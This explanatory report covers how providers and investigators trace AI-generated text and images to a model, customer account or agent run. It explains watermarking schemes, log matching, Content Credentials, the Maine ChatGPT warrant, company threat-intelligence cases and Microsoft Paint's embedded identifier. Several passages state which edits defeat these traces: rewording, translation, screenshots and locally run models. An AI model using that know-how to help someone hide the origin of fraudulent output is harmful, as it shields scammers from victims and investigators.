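# Tracing Harmful AI Outputs to the Deployment, Customer or Agent Run That Produced Them

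## What does it mean to trace an AI output?

Tracing an AI output, such as a message or picture, means working out which model produced it, which customer's account it was requested from, and sometimes which run of an automated program produced it. Detection is a narrower task: determining only whether an AI system made the output. Most of the public debate about marking AI content concerns detection.

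A romance scam shows why the difference matters. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a scammer whose bot uses ChatGPT through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The bot courts victims until they transfer large sums of money. Even if a perfect test for AI-written text existed, the victims would not think to run it. A messaging platform might run it and ban the bot, but the scammer would move to another platform. Once the fraud was discovered, the police could test the messages and confirm that a machine wrote them, but that would not help them make an arrest.

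In such a case, "Who made this?" has several correct answers, each useful for something different. From the model's name, the police learn which company to contact, and that company learns that its safeguards let love-scam scripts through. The deployment is the particular service in which the model was running, such as the developer's own chatbot, a copy on a cloud company's servers, or a companion app built by another firm. Knowing the deployment narrows down who holds the records. But to stop this scammer, somebody has to find the account, meaning the login or API key under which the provider serves and bills requests. Cohen and colleagues point out that once the account is known, the provider can cut off access, and the victims or the authorities can take legal action.

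The scammer may use one account to run dozens of AI agents at once. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions through tools such as e-mail or a web browser, and an agent run is one execution of that program on one task, with its own sequence of tool calls and outputs. Finding the run that produced a given message could show what instructions the agent had and which other victims it was writing to. This still wouldn't identify a person, because the account may be stolen or may belong to the companion-app firm, whose single API key serves all of its customers. Linking an account to a person takes evidence from outside the AI system, such as payment records.

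### Logs, signed metadata and watermarks

Three sources of evidence can link an output to its origin, and each depends on somebody having kept or held something.

A log is the provider's stored record of a request, its output, the account and the time. When an investigator brings a scam message, the provider searches its logs for a matching output and finds the account in the same entry. This doesn't require hiding anything in the text, but the provider must have kept the record and the investigator must know which provider to ask. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) mentions this approach as a way of detecting AI text and raises two objections: it requires scale and coordination, and storing every conversation reduces privacy.

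Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records how someone made or edited the file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. The common standard is Content Credentials, or C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The provider holds a signing key and need not store the output, and anyone with suitable software can read the note. But the note can get lost when other people handle the file. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ordinary ways this happens. Signed metadata is also of little use for chat messages, because text pasted into a chat window comes without a file, though the fake portrait that the scammer sends along might still have its credential.

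A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider adds to an output while generating it. The pattern is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. The provider has to watermark every output and protect the secret key needed to detect the pattern. Detection then requires the text and the key, but not the conversation or the model.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram need none of these, nor any help from the provider. They look for habits of phrasing, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag text by certain groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. They are nearly useless for tracing, because two customers of the same model get text with the same habits.

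### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and builds "watermarking" from "water", "mark" and "ing". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

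The watermark goes into the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both work, and the reader doesn't much care which one appears. Ordinarily a random number decides. With a watermark, that number is calculated from the secret key and the few preceding words. The result looks just as random to a reader, but someone who holds the key can repeat the calculation later and check whether the words in the text match it.

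SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Dathathri and colleagues introduced, does this by holding a small tournament between candidate tokens. The simplest version has one round. The model might, for example, give "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each. The software feeds the key and the last four tokens into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. That number determines a bit, 0 or 1, for each word. In this example, "overcast" gets the 1 and "grey" the 0. The software then draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher bit. Half of the time both draws are the same word, so the software keeps that word. The other half of the time they differ and "overcast" wins, which raises its probability in this spot to three quarters. After four different tokens the bits may be reversed, and over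 many sentences the model uses each word as often as it would without the watermark.

The number of 1s does change. The chosen word has a 1 with probability 5/8, averaged over all the ways the bits can fall, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. The detector recomputes the bits and counts the 1s.

A single choice is very weak evidence, since unmarked text also lands on a 1 half of the time. With 100 choices, the expected count is about 62 ones in marked text and 50 in unmarked text, but chance alone moves the count by about 5 in either direction, so the result is only suggestive. With 1,000 choices, the expected counts are 625 and 500, and chance moves them by about 16, which leaves very little doubt. The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the variation from chance grows only with its square root. This one-round version needs about 250 choices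 as free as the one between "overcast" and "grey" to catch 95% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

The full method uses more rounds to strengthen the signal in each token. With three rounds, eight candidates compete in pairs, the winners are paired again until one remains, and every round uses a fresh set of bits. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, and their basic score is the average of the bits over all tokens and rounds. Each added round strengthens the signal less, because the earlier rounds have already removed some of the randomness in the choice of token.

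Entropy measures this freedom. For a single token it is H = −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p runs over the probabilities of the candidates. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits. The surplus of 1s in the one-round example then falls from 12.5 percentage points to about half a point, and the detector needs some 600 times as many choices to reach the same confidence. No mark is possible when only one word can come next. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which "Mathematica" is the only right answer. Computer code leaves little room for a mark for the same reason. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger or more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, which suggests that better models may be harder to mark.

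A provider can make a watermark easier to detect by restricting the model's choice of words more. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* describes an influential early design that splits the vocabulary at each step into a "green" and a "red" list. Under its strictest rule, the model can use only green tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough for detection, with a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that unmarked text passes for marked. But a word the text needs, such as "Mathematica", will sometimes be on the red list, and the model will have to write something false or clumsy instead. SynthID-Text in its standard form avoids this problem. When Google tested it on roughly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked text differed by at most 0.02 percentage points, well within chance.

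### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a detector reports a watermark in text that has none, and a false negative occurs when it misses a watermark that is there. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

OpenAI published figures for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of marked psychology passages that were 200 tokens long (about 150 words) and about 95% of those twice that length. The rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the wording is less free. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

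Scam messages are mostly much shorter than this. The European code of practice under which several providers now mark their text exempts anything below 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, and a message like "good morning, my love" falls far below that limit. An investigator with a victim's whole chat history has more to work with, because the evidence from many short messages can in principle be combined into one score. Gaps in the history need not matter much. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), which applies the SynthID method to genetic sequences, explains that the bits depend on the neighbouring tokens and not on the position in the text, so a detector can rebuild them from any surviving stretch.

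A false positive rate of 1% may be small for a single text, but it produces many wrong flags at large volumes. If a dating platform ran such a detector over a million passages of 200 tokens, of which 1,000 came from the marked model, the detector would correctly flag about 800 of those and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 others. More than nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI had already raised the problem of large volumes when it explained its doubts about an earlier text watermark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, notes as a legal concern that a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation of having used AI. In tracing, the corresponding error is a false accusation, which names a particular user who did not produce the output. When the output is evidence of fraud,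 this is much worse for that person than being wrongly accused of using AI.

### Claude's watermark

The calculations so far address only whether a given system made the text. A watermark that shows only this is called a zero-bit watermark, and *MirrorMark* (2026) describes SynthID's tournament as zero-bit. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user number, but needs more text to do so. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, so even a flawless zero-bit detector would have left an investigator with more than 180 million possible users.

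In August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude, a version of SynthID-Text, to comply with European Union law. Anthropic applies it worldwide, in its own apps, through its API and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The watermark covers models released since 2 August and some older ones, though on six of the older models it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Because Anthropic applies the mark at the model level, a positive result does not show which deployment produced the text. Anthropic writes that someone with the key can determine only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text. The company says that the mark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a person, an organization or a chat. OpenAI's detector likewise reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark but does not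 identify the user.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports complaints from some users that the watermark secretly encodes who they are and so enables surveillance. The published method does not do this, because a single key for all customers leaves the same kind of pattern in everyone's text. But a provider could give each customer a separate key, and readers could not tell the difference by looking at the text, so for now users largely have to take Anthropic's word that the watermark does not identify them.

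A watermark means that Claude probably helped produce the text at some point. It doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark even though the ideas are someone else's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that has Claude tidy up a release its own staff wrote, which leaves an AI signature in the release. The absence of a watermark proves even less, because rewriting the text easily removes it.

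Few people can run the test. Anthropic offers its text detector to selected groups, including regulators, law enforcement, the media and independent researchers. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist whose 2022 proposal started this family of watermarks, told Byrne he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public (*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

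Whether the public can use the detector matters less for the romance scam, because the police can apply for access. If they ran a victim's chat history through it and got a high score, they would have good reason to send their request to Anthropic rather than Google or OpenAI. The score would not tell them which account was used, however. To identify the account, Anthropic would have to find the messages, or the requests that produced them, in its logs.

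## How do investigators trace outputs today?

Suppose the police have a long message from the romance scammer and good reason to think that ChatGPT wrote it. OpenAI can search its logs for the same words, and a match identifies the account. The company can then look up whatever else it holds about the customer, such as an e-mail address, a phone number, card details and the network addresses used to log in. The police can take these details to a bank or an internet provider, which may know the customer's name.

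The search needs distinctive text, because a phrase like "Good morning, my love" must occur in thousands of chats. A longer passage is nearly unique because the model made many free choices in writing it, which also leaves room for a watermark. If each token were a choice between two equally likely words, such as "overcast" and "grey", two people who typed the same prompt would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance (1 in 2⁴⁰) of getting the same first 40 tokens. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 had typed the scammer's prompt, the chance that anyone else received those 40 tokens would be less than one in a thousand. Code and factual answers leave the model less choice, so investigators need a longer passage to establish a match.

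Scammers also edit what the model gives them, so the provider needs to find near matches. A standard method cuts a text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and counts how many of those runs appear in each stored output. Changing one word alters at most eight runs. If a scammer changes a quarter of the words at random, a given run stays intact with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. In a 500-word message, that leaves about 50 intact runs, far more than two unrelated texts would share. OpenAI's watermark detector misses most texts with that many changes, so searching the log can help trace texts the detector misses.

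A search for the message's text can also match the chat of a worried victim who pasted it into ChatGPT to ask whether it was genuine. Before concluding that ChatGPT wrote the message, the investigator has to check that the words appear in the model's output and that the log entry is older than the message.

Only the provider can run the search, and outside investigators need a legal basis to ask for the results. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, allows the company to give user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Pfefferkorn (2026) explains in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI asks US agencies for a warrant for the text of chats.

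### The Maine warrant

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Brewster (2025) first reported the warrant in the Forbes article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*. Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, wanted to identify the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' network addresses. According to heise online's *Precedent*, agents had been looking for the administrator since 2019, and the suspect had a role in at least 15 forums with at least 300,000 users.

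While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies that had nothing to do with the crimes. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* quotes one prompt, "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" The administrator had also asked about a 200,000-word poem and pasted part of the reply into the chat, a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

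*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a warrant for whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific replies. Many Star Trek fans might have typed the prompt, but the replies made a false match highly unlikely. Pfefferkorn contrasts this with warrants that ask Google for everyone who searched for a certain street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

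OpenAI answered with a spreadsheet whose contents are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included the right account or how the company had searched. OpenAI's policy at the time asked agencies to identify the account themselves, which suggests that the company did not expect requests that started from a prompt. Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt and its reply, it could presumably also list every account that had entered a given prompt. It remained unclear how far back such a search can reach and how much work it takes.

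heise online reports that the agents did not need the spreadsheet in the end, because the suspect had given himself away in the undercover chats. He had mentioned living in Germany for seven years, a father who served in Afghanistan, and medical examinations. He had also said that he was too overweight for a job with the military. According to the criminal complaint, which Gizmodo quotes, agents checked that last detail with military recruiters, who remembered an applicant over the permitted weight. These details led agents to a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy.

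Reports disagree about what the agents wanted from OpenAI. Gizmodo writes that they did not ask for identifying information because they believed they already knew who the administrator was. Brewster's article, as quoted by Pfefferkorn, says the warrant required OpenAI to provide names, addresses and payment data, among other things, and heise online gives the same list. Brewster's version looks more reliable, since Pfefferkorn also describes the agent's sworn statement as part of an effort to identify the administrator. Both versions may be partly right, because if the agents already had a name in mind, billing details in that name would have helped confirm it.

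### Cases from the companies' own investigators

AI companies can search their own logs without a warrant, and their threat reports give more detail on how investigators link accounts to outputs. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025.

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later case, an operation OpenAI named No Bell, which placed articles praising Russia and criticizing Western countries on African news sites. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI investigated and found a ChatGPT account that likely originated in Russia. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists.

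OpenAI's investigators connected the account to the articles by matching their text. On a Ghanaian website, they found an article that the account had generated, with the em-dashes removed. The removal had garbled one sentence but left the rest easy to match. OpenAI banned the account, and Meta banned the Facebook pages that had posted some of the account's output. The report does not mention any arrests.

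Timing helped in another case from the same report, an operation defending an alleged Russian cult leader who was under arrest in Argentina. Commenters attacked the Argentinian edition of Rolling Stone for its coverage and pointed readers to an article that supposedly refuted it. OpenAI's records showed that a Russian-speaking ChatGPT user had edited the article on 26 October 2025, the day before it was published, so the user could not have been a reader who copied the published version.

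A case from July 2026 is closer to the romance scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably in or around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. WhatsApp provided the first lead. Once OpenAI had identified the accounts, most of the evidence came from their chats, which included messages to targets, images of forged passports, and lists of employees' debts and fines. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities. It reports no arrests, and it warns that some of the people using the accounts may have been trafficked.

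Chats can reveal more about a user than billing records, which may show only a stolen card number. In an earlier Cambodian case, which OpenAI named Date Bait, scammers used both ChatGPT accounts and API access to run a fake dating service for Indonesian men. At least one user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

Investigators sometimes use evidence from outside the platform to identify who is behind an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups, and it banned them. In the published case, OpenAI does not say whether investigators noticed the accounts or the channel first.

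Investigators may also compare posts with logs and find no match. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators matched posts on X criticizing American tariffs to a group of ChatGPT accounts. Other X accounts in the same network claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The investigators connected the two groups of X accounts through reposts and through comments on the same post within a few hours. They could not tell from OpenAI's logs whether a person or another company's model wrote the posts about stolen data.

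Anthropic's investigators often start with the account. The company's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways it notices misuse: automated detection, its enforcement team, partners, and public sources. For a set of cases in 2025, Anthropic used classifiers, which are programs that flag potentially harmful requests and replies, and Clio, a tool that helps analysts find patterns across large numbers of conversations. One investigation exposed a business that ran influence campaigns for several clients. Investigators identified the operation from its conversations, without needing to find a suspicious post first.

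TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which monitoring also led to a conviction. A ChatGPT user repeatedly wrote about plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI, which scans chats for signs of danger and has staff review what the software finds, contacted the FBI. Local police identified the woman and learned that the man had been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats, and was sentenced to eight years of probation. Investigators would probably have started by tracing the anonymous messages, but police already had his ChatGPT account when they learned of them.

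### When the logs have no answer

A search fails if the provider has deleted the text. SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025) reports that OpenAI keeps chat data for up to 30 days, or longer for legal or security reasons. Some chats have been kept much longer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in late 2025 a judge ordered the company to give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it over copyright. Those logs went back to December 2022, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025).

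The 30 days most likely begin when a user deletes a chat. If so, a scammer who keeps their chats may leave years of evidence, but only about a month's worth remains if they delete every chat. Romance scams can last longer than a month, and victims often take time to realize what has happened, so the earliest messages may be gone before anyone asks for them.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor outputs. The provider still bills these customers and can see that an account was active, but it has no text to search. If the companion-app firm in the scam example had such an agreement, investigators would have to rely on the firm's own logs, if it kept any.

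Heavier editing makes the search fail even when the provider still has the original output. If a scammer runs ChatGPT's English through another company's translator, the message the victim receives shares no eight-word sequence with the stored text. The provider could search by meaning instead of wording, but thousands of scam messages mean roughly the same thing.

When a model runs on the user's own computer, the provider has no logs to search. OpenAI encountered this problem with a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model and described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned about the campaign from these requests, but an investigator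 who started from the campaign's posts would have found no matching output in OpenAI's logs.

Records of a single operation may be split among several companies. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini appeared to have made. Google's logs might hold the original picture and OpenAI's the altered one.

### The identifier in Microsoft's pictures

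Searching for a picture has its own difficulty, because resizing or compression changes the data without changing what people see. A provider can search for near-duplicates, but *InvisMark*, a Microsoft paper (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), notes that these matches are often imprecise and that a person then has to check them. The paper proposes hiding an identifier in the picture. Whoever finds the picture can then read the identifier and search a database for an exact match.

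Microsoft Paint embeds a request identifier in the pictures it generates with AI, according to an analysis published in August 2026 by Xusheng Li, a software developer at Vector 35. Li took apart the Windows apps Paint and Photos and reproduced Paint's requests to Microsoft's server. Paint can run the image model locally on computers with a suitable chip, but CyberInsider's account of Li's work explains that it first sends the prompt and the chosen style to Microsoft for moderation. The server returns a revised prompt, an identifier for the prompt, and a separate 16-byte watermark identifier that is unique to the request. After the model has made the picture, Paint writes the watermark identifier into both the pixels and the picture's Content Credentials.

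The hidden mark changes pixels too slightly to see. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) reports that in one test it changed 193,376 pixels of a 512-by-512 image, or about 74%. Turning off the visible Copilot logo does not turn off the hidden mark. If the marking fails, Paint treats the whole generation as failed, while Photos records an error and returns the picture anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*.

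The hidden message is 144 bits long. The identifier takes up 128 of them, and the other 16 presumably help with reading it or checking it for errors. Paint writes every bit several times in different parts of the picture, apparently to guard against reading errors. In tests by Xu and colleagues, their decoder read 97.5% of the bits correctly in AI-generated pictures after JPEG compression, the ordinary way of shrinking a photo file. If the errors were independent, all 128 bits of an identifier would come out right only about 4% of the time. With five copies of every bit and a majority vote, that would rise to about 98%. The Content Credentials in one of Li's examples list Microsoft's InvisMark as the method, although Paint's version may differ from the published one.

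A misread identifier is unlikely to implicate the wrong customer. Sixteen bytes allow about 3 × 10³⁸ values, so even if Microsoft had issued a trillion identifiers, a garbled one would almost certainly match no record. Searching by text is more likely to implicate the wrong customer, because two customers can easily send similar messages.

Li's analysis shows that Microsoft issues the identifier and the apps embed it. Publications disagree about whether Microsoft can trace the identifier to a customer. Office Watch calls it "a per image and per user tracking tag" and tells readers it can point back to them personally. CyberInsider finds that it appears to be tied to a single generation rather than to a user or a device. Tom's Hardware interprets the marks as intended only to show that AI had a role in the picture.

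Office Watch has some evidence for its view. The AI image tool in Paint requires users to sign in with a Microsoft account, and Microsoft says on its support page that it collects user and device identifiers, along with prompts, to prevent abuse. Paint also sends the previous prompt's identifier with the next request, which lets Microsoft connect the prompts in a session. Microsoft therefore receives everything it would need to build a table linking identifiers to accounts, but this evidence doesn't show whether it keeps such a table, or for how long.

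A unique number for every picture can have a use other than tracing, although European law requires only a machine-readable mark. Xu and colleagues wanted to restore Content Credentials after somebody had stripped them from a file. The identifier in the pixels leads to a stored copy of the credentials, which requires a different number for each picture but no record of who made it. Microsoft could be using the identifier for this purpose, for tracing, or for both. Li's analysis of the software on the user's computer can't show which, because that depends on what Microsoft's servers do with the identifier.

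If Microsoft does keep the link, it can trace pictures using less storage than a full log, because it needs to keep only a short entry with the identifier, the account and the time, not the picture itself. Taking a screenshot would remove the Content Credentials but might leave the mark in the pixels. Microsoft could no longer trace a picture this way after deleting its entry, and someone can avoid the mark by installing an open image model such as Stable Diffusion. The coverage of Li's work mentions no case of anyone using the identifier to find who made a picture.

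### How often has an output led to the culprit?

Governments are asking OpenAI for data much more often than they did two years ago. The company counts content requests, which seek the text of chats or files, separately from requests for other account data. The first two rows below come from the 2024 and 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and the third from its *Trust & transparency* page.

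| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, up from 17 a year earlier. The counts do not separate requests that named an account from those in which an agency supplied text and asked who had produced it. OpenAI told agencies in its 2025 policy to identify the account, so most requests probably named one. Pfefferkorn points out that when the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, it already knew who the suspect was and could say whose account it wanted.

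Monitoring operates on a much larger scale. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, nearly a thousand times the number of content requests it received from governments. Many of these reports may lead nowhere, so the ratio measures how much each route is used, not how well it works. TechSpot notes that in many cases police can get chats without the AI company's records, and cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years.

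Public evidence suggests that tracing from an output has rarely been decisive. In Maine, the agents had unusually good material, with a prompt and two long replies that the suspect himself had attributed to ChatGPT, but they still appear to have identified him by other means. The leads from Meta and WhatsApp are better evidence that such tracing can work, because they pointed OpenAI to accounts that it then banned. But OpenAI does not say what those leads contained. If WhatsApp sent the scammers' phone numbers, for example, OpenAI could have looked up the accounts without matching any messages.

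The public record is also incomplete. Companies have reasons to hide their methods from the people they are trying to catch, and Pfefferkorn notes that other warrants like the one in Maine may still be sealed.

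## How much text does it take to identify one user?

A watermark that carries a user number would let a provider trace a message even after deleting the conversation. The provider would only have to keep a list of which number belongs to which account.

A chatbot with 1.2 billion users would need 31-bit user numbers, because 30 bits give only about 1.07 billion different numbers. Checking for the watermark in Claude's text gives a single yes-or-no result. To identify a user, all 31 bits must be read correctly, because one wrong bit may point to somebody else's account. Identifying a user therefore takes more text than detecting AI, even when nobody has mixed several users' outputs to confuse the trace.

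### A separate key for each user

The simplest design keeps the yes-or-no watermark and gives every user a different secret key. The software may favor "overcast" in a given sentence with one user's key and "grey" with another's. To trace a text, the provider scores it with every key and looks for a user whose score is too high to be chance.

Checking a 200-token message against 1.2 billion keys requires 240 billion token scores. A computer that calculates 100 million scores per second would need 40 minutes, which is acceptable for one police request but far too slow for checking every message on a dating platform.

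*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design of this kind, with one key for each possible message. Later papers call it Cycle-Shift because it derives the keys by rotating a single list of random scores. It works very well for short messages because every token provides evidence about the whole message. In ETH Zurich tests reported in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026), it recovered 98.3% of 8-bit messages, more than any other method compared at the same text quality. But 8 bits distinguish only 256 users, and the tested version could handle at most about 17 bits, enough for roughly 130,000 users.

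### A user number in the text

The alternative is to use one key for all customers and hide the user number in the text as a payload. Google's tournament can do this with a small change. Suppose the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. To write a 1 in the payload, the software keeps "overcast", the candidate with the higher bit, as before. To write a 0, it keeps "grey" instead. A detector then reads the payload bit as 1 if the key gives the text's words more 1s than 0s, and otherwise as 0. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this reversal to make SynthID-Text carry a message.

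Each such choice encodes one bit, so the software has to spread a longer number across the tokens. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) introduced MPAC, a method that assigns each token to one bit of the number. Before choosing a token, the software hashes the key and the preceding tokens. The hash determines a position in the user number, say the 12th of 32 bits, and a split of the vocabulary into two halves. If the 12th bit is 0, the software makes tokens in the first half more likely, and if it is 1, tokens in the second half. To recover the number, the provider repeats the calculation for every token in the text, counts each token as a vote for 0 or 1 at its assigned position, and takes the majority at each position.

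This design doesn't search through the users. When *Advancing Beyond Identification* compared the two methods, going from 16 to 24 bits raised Cycle-Shift's generation time from 14 to 50 seconds per sample but didn't change MPAC's.

The drawback is that each bit gets few votes. In a 200-token text, each of 32 bits gets about six votes on average, and because the hash function assigns them at random, there is a 5% chance that at least one bit gets none. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested MPAC with 16-bit messages and found that it read 95.1% of the bits correctly from 500 tokens and 83.6% from 100. If the errors were independent, all 16 bits would be correct in about 45% of the 500-token texts and 6% of the 100-token texts.

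An error-correcting code can repair some of these errors by adding extra bits, calculated from the user number, that let the decoder work out the number even if it misreads a few bits. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method using such a code recovered 97.6% of 20-bit messages from 200 tokens, compared with 49.2% for MPAC. Twenty bits are enough for about a million users.

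### Every bit in every token

In May 2026 Gloaguen and colleagues published a scheme in which every token carries evidence about every bit. For a 32-bit number, the software splits the vocabulary 32 times before each token, once for each bit. Let gᵢ(u) be the random 0 or 1 that the i-th split gives to token u, and let mᵢ be the i-th bit of the user's number. The token agrees with that bit if the two are equal:

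aᵢ(u) = gᵢ(u) if mᵢ = 1, and 1 − gᵢ(u) if mᵢ = 0

The token's score is the number of bits it agrees with:

S(u) = a₁(u) + a₂(u) + … + a₃₂(u)

These scores follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 32 coin tosses, which gives the scheme its name. In the simplest version, the software then changes the model's own probability p(u) to

q(u) ∝ p(u) · e^(βS(u))

where β sets the strength of the mark, and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a three-bit number, 010. If "overcast" has the bits 011 and "grey" has 101, "overcast" agrees in two places and "grey" in none, so the software favors "overcast".

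To read the number from a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the provider recomputes their bits and takes a majority vote for each i:

m̂ᵢ = 1 if gᵢ(x₁) + gᵢ(x₂) + … + gᵢ(x_T) > T/2, and 0 otherwise

Every bit now gets T votes instead of about T/32, so no bit goes without votes, though each vote is weaker because a single token rarely matches all 32 bits. An improved version tracks which bits are falling behind during generation and favors them.

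With 32-bit numbers and 500 tokens, the new scheme read more than 90% of the bits correctly, compared with about 80% for the best older method. Recovering every bit of a number was still difficult. With settings that preserved most of the model's ability in mathematics and programming, the new scheme fully recovered at most 17.3% of 32-bit numbers from texts of 250 to 350 tokens, and the best older method recovered 6.0%.

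### The shortest text that can identify a user

However good the encoding, a text can carry only as much information as the model's freedom of choice allows. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, worked out the minimum length for watermarks that leave the model's output distribution intact, so that nobody without the keys can see a difference. To name one of N users, the provider needs about

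n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / h

tokens. Here h is the entropy rate, the average freedom of choice per token, in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a free choice between two equally likely words is worth 0.69 nats. The δ stands for the risk of a false accusation. The provider accuses any particular innocent user with probability at most δ/N, so the risk for all of them together is at most δ.

For 1.2 billion users and a δ of one in a million, ln N is 20.9 and ln(1/δ) is 13.8, which adds up to 34.7 nats. At an entropy rate of 0.5 nats per token, the text has to be about 70 tokens long, or about 50 words. At 0.05 nats per token, which might apply to code or a list of facts, it has to be about 700 tokens.

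These two rates are only illustrations. Li and colleagues measured 3.8 nats per token for GPT-2, from 2019, and 2.3 for a small Qwen model from 2024. Gloaguen and colleagues measured how predictable Llama 3.1 8B's answers were to a larger model, and their figure implies an entropy rate of at most about 1.15 nats per token.

The amount of text needed grows slowly with the number of users. A company with 12,000 customers has a hundred-thousandth as many users but still needs 23.2 nats, or two thirds as much text. If the police have narrowed the search to ten suspects, they need 16.1 nats, or about 32 tokens at the higher of the two illustrative rates.

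Li and colleagues use a simple watermark to show that this length is enough. Each user's key is a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. To choose each token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens, giving each a segment as long as its probability. It then writes the token whose segment contains the next number in the user's key. The provider can later repeat this process with a user's key and check whether it produces exactly the text in question.

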